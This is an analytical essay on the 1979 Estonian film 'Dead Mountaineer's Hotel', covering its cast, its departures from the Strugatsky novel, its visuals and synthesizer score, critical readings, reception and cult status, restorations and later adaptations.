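The cast came from all three Baltic republics. Uldis Pūcītis, who plays Glebsky, was a Latvian who spoke no Estonian, so the Estonian actor Aarne Üksküla dubbed his lines. Another Latvian plays Moses, and Lithuanians play Mrs Moses and Brun. The Estonian Jüri Järvet, who had been Dr Snaut in Andrei Tarkovsky's *Solaris*, plays the hotel's owner. (The credits spell some names differently, with Snewahr, Simonet and Hinckus for Snevar, Simone and Hinkus.)

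Kromanov never names the country, but the signs are in French, and Danielle Burgos (2021), on the film site Screen Slate, also spotted Marlboro cigarettes and Toyotas. The foreign setting was useful because, according to the Estonian Film Institute, Soviet officials tolerated doubts, vices and mistakes on screen if the characters were Westerners. The film could therefore show a very Soviet figure, a policeman who follows rules blindly and interprets them as narrowly as possible, because the rules belonged to another country.

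### What changed from the novel

Glebsky comes to the hotel on holiday in the novel, but in the film an anonymous caller summons him, and Snevar tells him at the desk that nobody there telephoned. He is therefore on duty before anything has happened and has a reason to treat the guests as suspects. This makes him less pleasant company, but his behaviour is easier to excuse because he was called there as a policeman.

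Kromanov returns to the telephone later, when Glebsky stares at the receiver because he has to decide what to do about the suitcase. "I wanted the phone to talk and tell me what to do," he says in voice-over. The novel's Glebsky feels something similar when Simone and Snevar overpower him and he no longer has to choose.

Erickson noticed another change from the novel. Glebsky's own shout seems to set off the avalanche, which would mean the inspector cut off his own reinforcements.

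The magician, Du Barnstoker, is not in the cast list. Brun is now plainly a young woman, and she and Olaf are a couple. The Estonian Film Institute describes her as shocked both by his apparent death and by the discovery that he is a robot. At least one person in the film therefore minds losing Olaf for his own sake, though her distress doesn't show that he felt anything for her.

The Champion's gangsters have also become more political. The Institute calls them terrorists, and Pinkerton describes a syndicate that claims to "fight for justice" and could belong to the far left or the far right. This makes Moses look a little less foolish, since plenty of well-informed humans have joined violent movements for a good cause. Both accounts blame the group for the final attack, so Page's claim that Glebsky calls in the military looks more doubtful.

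### Light, glass and a synthesizer

For most of the film, the plot gives the audience no firm reason to think anyone isn't human, so Kromanov has to make the guests seem strange by other means, starting with the light. Pinkerton explains that the cinematographer, Jüri Sillart, used the snow as a giant reflector and often pointed the camera towards the winter sun, filling the frame with lens flare. The opening shots look down on the mountains from a helicopter or, as Pinkerton puts it, "some other unidentified flying object".

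The hotel's interior is dark and full of crystal, chrome and glass. A black-and-white portrait of the dead climber, four feet tall, hangs in the lobby under a halo of red neon. Erickson describes how panels, doorways and pictures divide the screen into rectangles, while long lenses flatten the space so that the guests seem sandwiched between sheets of glass. Neither Erickson nor Pinkerton could work out the layout of the building. This confusion would be unsettling in any film, but in a locked-room mystery it also stops the audience from checking who could have got where. Erickson suspects the framing may be tight simply because Sillart did not have enough lamps to light more of the set.

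The guests' appearance adds to the unease. Vyacheslav Zaitsev, one of the best-known Soviet fashion designers, worked on the costumes. Burgos noticed boyish women and men with too much rouge. Erickson thought Olaf's and Brun's make-up changed from shot to shot, and wondered whether they were shape-shifters. Brun is human, however, so the make-up is not a reliable clue to which guests are human.

The billiards game is a better clue. Olaf cannot follow Simone's figures of speech, but he pots every ball. In hindsight, both fit a machine. The Estonian Film Institute's essay compares his shots with Glebsky's way of thinking, in which every cause has one predictable effect, and points out that such accuracy takes all the fun out of the game.

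Kromanov wanted the music to carry ideas that he could not put into pictures or words. His friend Arvo Pärt, Estonia's most famous composer, was supposed to write it but, as Burgos explains, had prolonged difficulties with Soviet officials. Sven Grünberg, who had co-founded the progressive rock band MESS at seventeen, took over at short notice. The budget limited him to a little time in Moscow with a Synthi 100, a large British synthesizer named in the opening credits.

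Page describes the result as shrill and metallic, with long notes that waver in tempo and pile up like echoes in a cave, so that it sounds both mechanical and organic. Viewers hear it over shots of snow and treetops long before any character mentions robots.

### The dance in the bar

The dance follows Glebsky's defeat at billiards. The guests gather in the bar, and a rock song with a wailing guitar replaces Grünberg's main theme. Page writes that a yellow tint spreads through the picture, and that gold and orange light bounces off the wall lamps and bottles as Glebsky gets drunk. The camera spirals round the floor and shows the dancers only in glimpses. Viewers can see that the dancers are moving oddly but cannot watch any of them long enough to say what is wrong.

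Glebsky gets much more attention. According to the Estonian Film Institute's essay, the camera sometimes moves with him but mostly stays on his rigid face, and Page describes green and red spotlights flickering across it. He then joins the dancing, with movements that Pinkerton calls choppy, tentative and uptight compared with everyone else's abandon. Olaf, played by the ballet dancer Tiit Härm, is far more at ease, and Erickson could not read his dancing as conventionally masculine or feminine. Erickson also thought the music excited the guests as if their own world had no music.

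At this point a viewer would probably pick Glebsky, the policeman, as the impostor. The dancing shows how distant he is from the group he will soon have to judge. It doesn't reveal who is human, because Simone and Brun are people and fit in with the others perfectly well.

The scene also gives him an excuse to ignore what he sees, because the colours and the spinning camera may show a drunk man's impression of an ordinary party.

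### Noir, gender and Soviet power

Eva Näripea and Henriette Cederlöf, in their 2015 article *Genre and Gender in the Dead Mountaineer's Hotel*, see the film as a blend of science fiction and film noir, the shadowy style of American crime films of the 1940s. They find the noir mainly in how the film looks. Gomel, in *Utopia in the Mud*, a chapter on nature in Soviet science fiction films, adds the chain-smoking detective, the claustrophobia and the femme fatale who turns out to be a robot. The noir label fits the interiors better than the blazing snow outside, and it doesn't fit Glebsky's behaviour, because the typical noir detective breaks the rules to follow a private code and Glebsky's only code is the rules. Gomel also calls the novel an alien invasion thriller, but the invasion is the inspector's theory of the case and doesn't happen in the novel.

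Näripea and Cederlöf also read the film politically. They think it touches on Soviet nationalism and its threat to the language, culture and existence of non-Russian peoples. They argue that the film's refusal to treat heterosexuality as the only norm parallels its attack on a state that fought every kind of otherness. The circumstances lend this reading some support. Kromanov made the film in Estonian with a Baltic cast for a studio that answered to Moscow, and most Soviet audiences would have needed the Russian dub.

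The gender argument depends mostly on Olaf. New East Digital Archive's *Dead Mountaineer's Hotel is an Estonian sci-fi mystery set among snowy vistas* (2022) calls the novel's confusion over Brun's sex "virtually absent" from the film. Kromanov seems to have kept some of the ambiguity and moved it to Olaf, the robot.

The story is awkward as an allegory of small nations. Two Russians wrote it, and the visitors have better technology than anyone on Earth and came to observe the natives. Moses also took part in robberies, which doesn't suit a parable about a persecuted people. Kromanov's life fits the theme of the outsider more closely. After Kromanov's death, Raimund Felt, who had managed the production, said that the director "didn't completely fit into the cultural picture of our republic".

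Page reads the film as a story about surveillance. Glebsky stalks and questions the guests as the Soviet government watched its citizens, and he distrusts anybody who departs from the norm. Page's main example is the billiards game, in which Olaf climbs on the table flirtatiously and wins, and Glebsky takes it as an affront to his masculinity. This reading explains why the inspector seems so hostile before there is a body, but it explains less afterwards, because any detective would then question the guests. It also leaves out Moses, who is at the hotel as an observer himself and has presumably been watching people for longer than Glebsky.

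If the film was clearly about the Soviet state, it is surprising that officials passed it. The foreign setting partly explains why they did. They may also have been looking for the wrong thing, since the head official at Goskino, the state film committee, was convinced that the crew was smuggling in music by Pink Floyd. Pinkerton prefers a less specific target and quotes Boris Dralyuk's view that Glebsky, who is neither quite Russian nor quite Western, stands for both. This seems right, because the inspector's faults are common wherever people have superiors.

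Cederlöf's Stockholm University thesis, *Alien places in late Soviet science fiction* (2014), sets the film in a longer history. Cederlöf argues that between the 1960s and the 1970s, Soviet interest moved from science and an optimistic future to art, religion and philosophy, and that science fiction moved with it, from utopia to "heterotopia". This is Michel Foucault's word for a place set apart from ordinary life, where its usual arrangements are disturbed or reversed. In the Strugatskys' novels of the time, this place is largely a version of the West.

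Cederlöf also finds a persistent Gothic strain in the novels, which resurfaces in the films. This one shows it clearly in the lonely house, the portrait of a dead man and the woman who seems to die and get up again. The films also reflect a budding Soviet consumer culture, seen here in Zaitsev's clothes and the chrome fittings. But a change that affected a whole decade of science fiction cannot explain what is peculiar to this story. Gothic fiction often leaves the supernatural unexplained, whereas Simone gives the strange events a technical explanation involving batteries.

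Erickson's more basic complaint is that most of the brothers' ideas come out only in dialogue. Erickson thinks an average American reviewer would say that the film never dramatizes them. This is a fair criticism of the last third, where, as in the novel, someone has to explain the aliens to the inspector. It is less fair to the billiards and dance scenes, which suggest a good deal about the guests without explanation. The film also shows Moses escaping across the snow at tremendous speed on a robot's shoulders. Pinkerton thinks this puts Moses's story beyond question, though Erickson still wasn't sure.

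Cinemateca Portuguesa's *Hukkunud Alpinisti hotell* (2023), a programme note for a Lisbon screening, picks out a character's remark that if the others are androids, the speaker might be one too, and compares it with the doubts about the detective in *Blade Runner*. Erickson rejects the theory that Glebsky is a robot, and nothing in the plot requires it.

### Is it a cult film?

A cult film usually has a small, devoted following that keeps rewatching it, often after the wider public has ignored it. Late-night screenings and collectors' editions are typical signs.

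By that definition, the film was not a cult film at first. It opened in Tartu on 24 August 1979 and reached Moscow the following January. By 1980 it had drawn 17.5 million people across the Soviet Union, according to Estonian World's *Estonian sci-fi classic Dead Mountaineer's Hotel to screen at Berlinale Classics*. Only about 44,000 of those viewers were in Estonia, a small fraction of the home audience for *The Last Relic*.

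The film's early prizes, which went mostly to its crew, show that professionals admired it but not that it had a cult following. The Estonian film database records that in 1979 a Soviet competition at Shostka gave Sillart a third prize for the best use of Soviet-made colour film stock. At the Estonian festival of 1980, Sillart and Virve won first prizes for their work on this film and another, *Wild Violets*, and Grünberg won a special prize for novelty in film music. The film won the Silver Asteroid at the science fiction festival in Trieste, Italy, also in 1980.

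The film is now considered a national classic in Estonia. The Estonian Film Institute chose it as one of seven films for its catalogue of classics and says it is continuously listed among the most valuable Estonian films. The Institute cites no poll, and it is hardly neutral, since it looks after the Tallinnfilm collection. Firmer evidence is that people have paid for a digital restoration, which opened in a Tallinn cinema in October 2009, and a graphic novel based on both the book and the film, which followed in 2020.

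Audiences abroad discovered the film later, but before the 2020s. Erickson repeats an IMDb claim that nobody outside the old Soviet bloc had seen it until then, but it had already won a prize at Trieste. The Estonian Film Institute's festival list also includes Copenhagen in 2011, Belgium's Offscreen festival in 2012 and Trento in 2019, and Burgos saw the film in New York in 2012 and 2017. But the list has no foreign festivals between 1980 and 2011, so the claim is close to true for those thirty years.

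The foreign following looks much more like a cult. The Austin Film Society has shown the film in its late-night series, and according to the Cinemateca Portuguesa's note, Grünberg's score has a following at least as large as the film's. The note also repeats a story that Tarkovsky admitted Kromanov had outdone him, but it gives no source, and admirers of a neglected film have good reason to repeat such a story.

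In 2026 the film became much easier to see. On 13 February the Berlin film festival showed a new restoration by Deaf Crocodile, an American distributor, in its Berlinale Classics programme, which had included only one Estonian film before. Berlinale (2026) billed the screening as the world premiere of the digitally restored version, which must mean the new restoration, since an earlier one had premiered in Tallinn in 2009. Deaf Crocodile released a 4K disc on 31 March, with the original Estonian voices, a commentary and a 60-page booklet. Metrograph screened the film in May. Another Estonian World article, *Estonian sci-fi classic "Dead Mountaineer's Hotel" to screen in Shanghai*, reported that the Shanghai festival had selected it for June, alongside restorations of films by Miloš Forman and Martin Scorsese. If this continues, the label "cult" may soon fit the film as poorly abroad as it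 does in Estonia.

### Other adaptations

Stanisław Wohl filmed the story for Polish television in 1976, three years before Kromanov's film, and Michał Kwieciński made another Polish television version in 1993. The story also became a point-and-click video game, which New East Digital Archive dates to 2009.

A new Russian film of the novel is due in cinemas on 28 January 2027. Isaev (2026), in a *Rossiyskaya Gazeta* report on its latest trailer, names Alexander Domogarov Jr. as director and Evgeny Tsyganov as Glebsky. A letter warning of a planned murder brings the inspector to the hotel, so he arrives on business, as he does in Kromanov's film. Domogarov has said that the film is not a literal adaptation. Lazovsky, writing for the Russian site Lifehacker, reports new storylines and more screen time for Mrs Moses, Simone and Brun, and quotes the director as saying that the brothers' message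 is unchanged. In mid-October, an *Argumenty Nedeli* (2026) article on two Strugatsky television series released within a month of each other that autumn still gave the film's release date as January.
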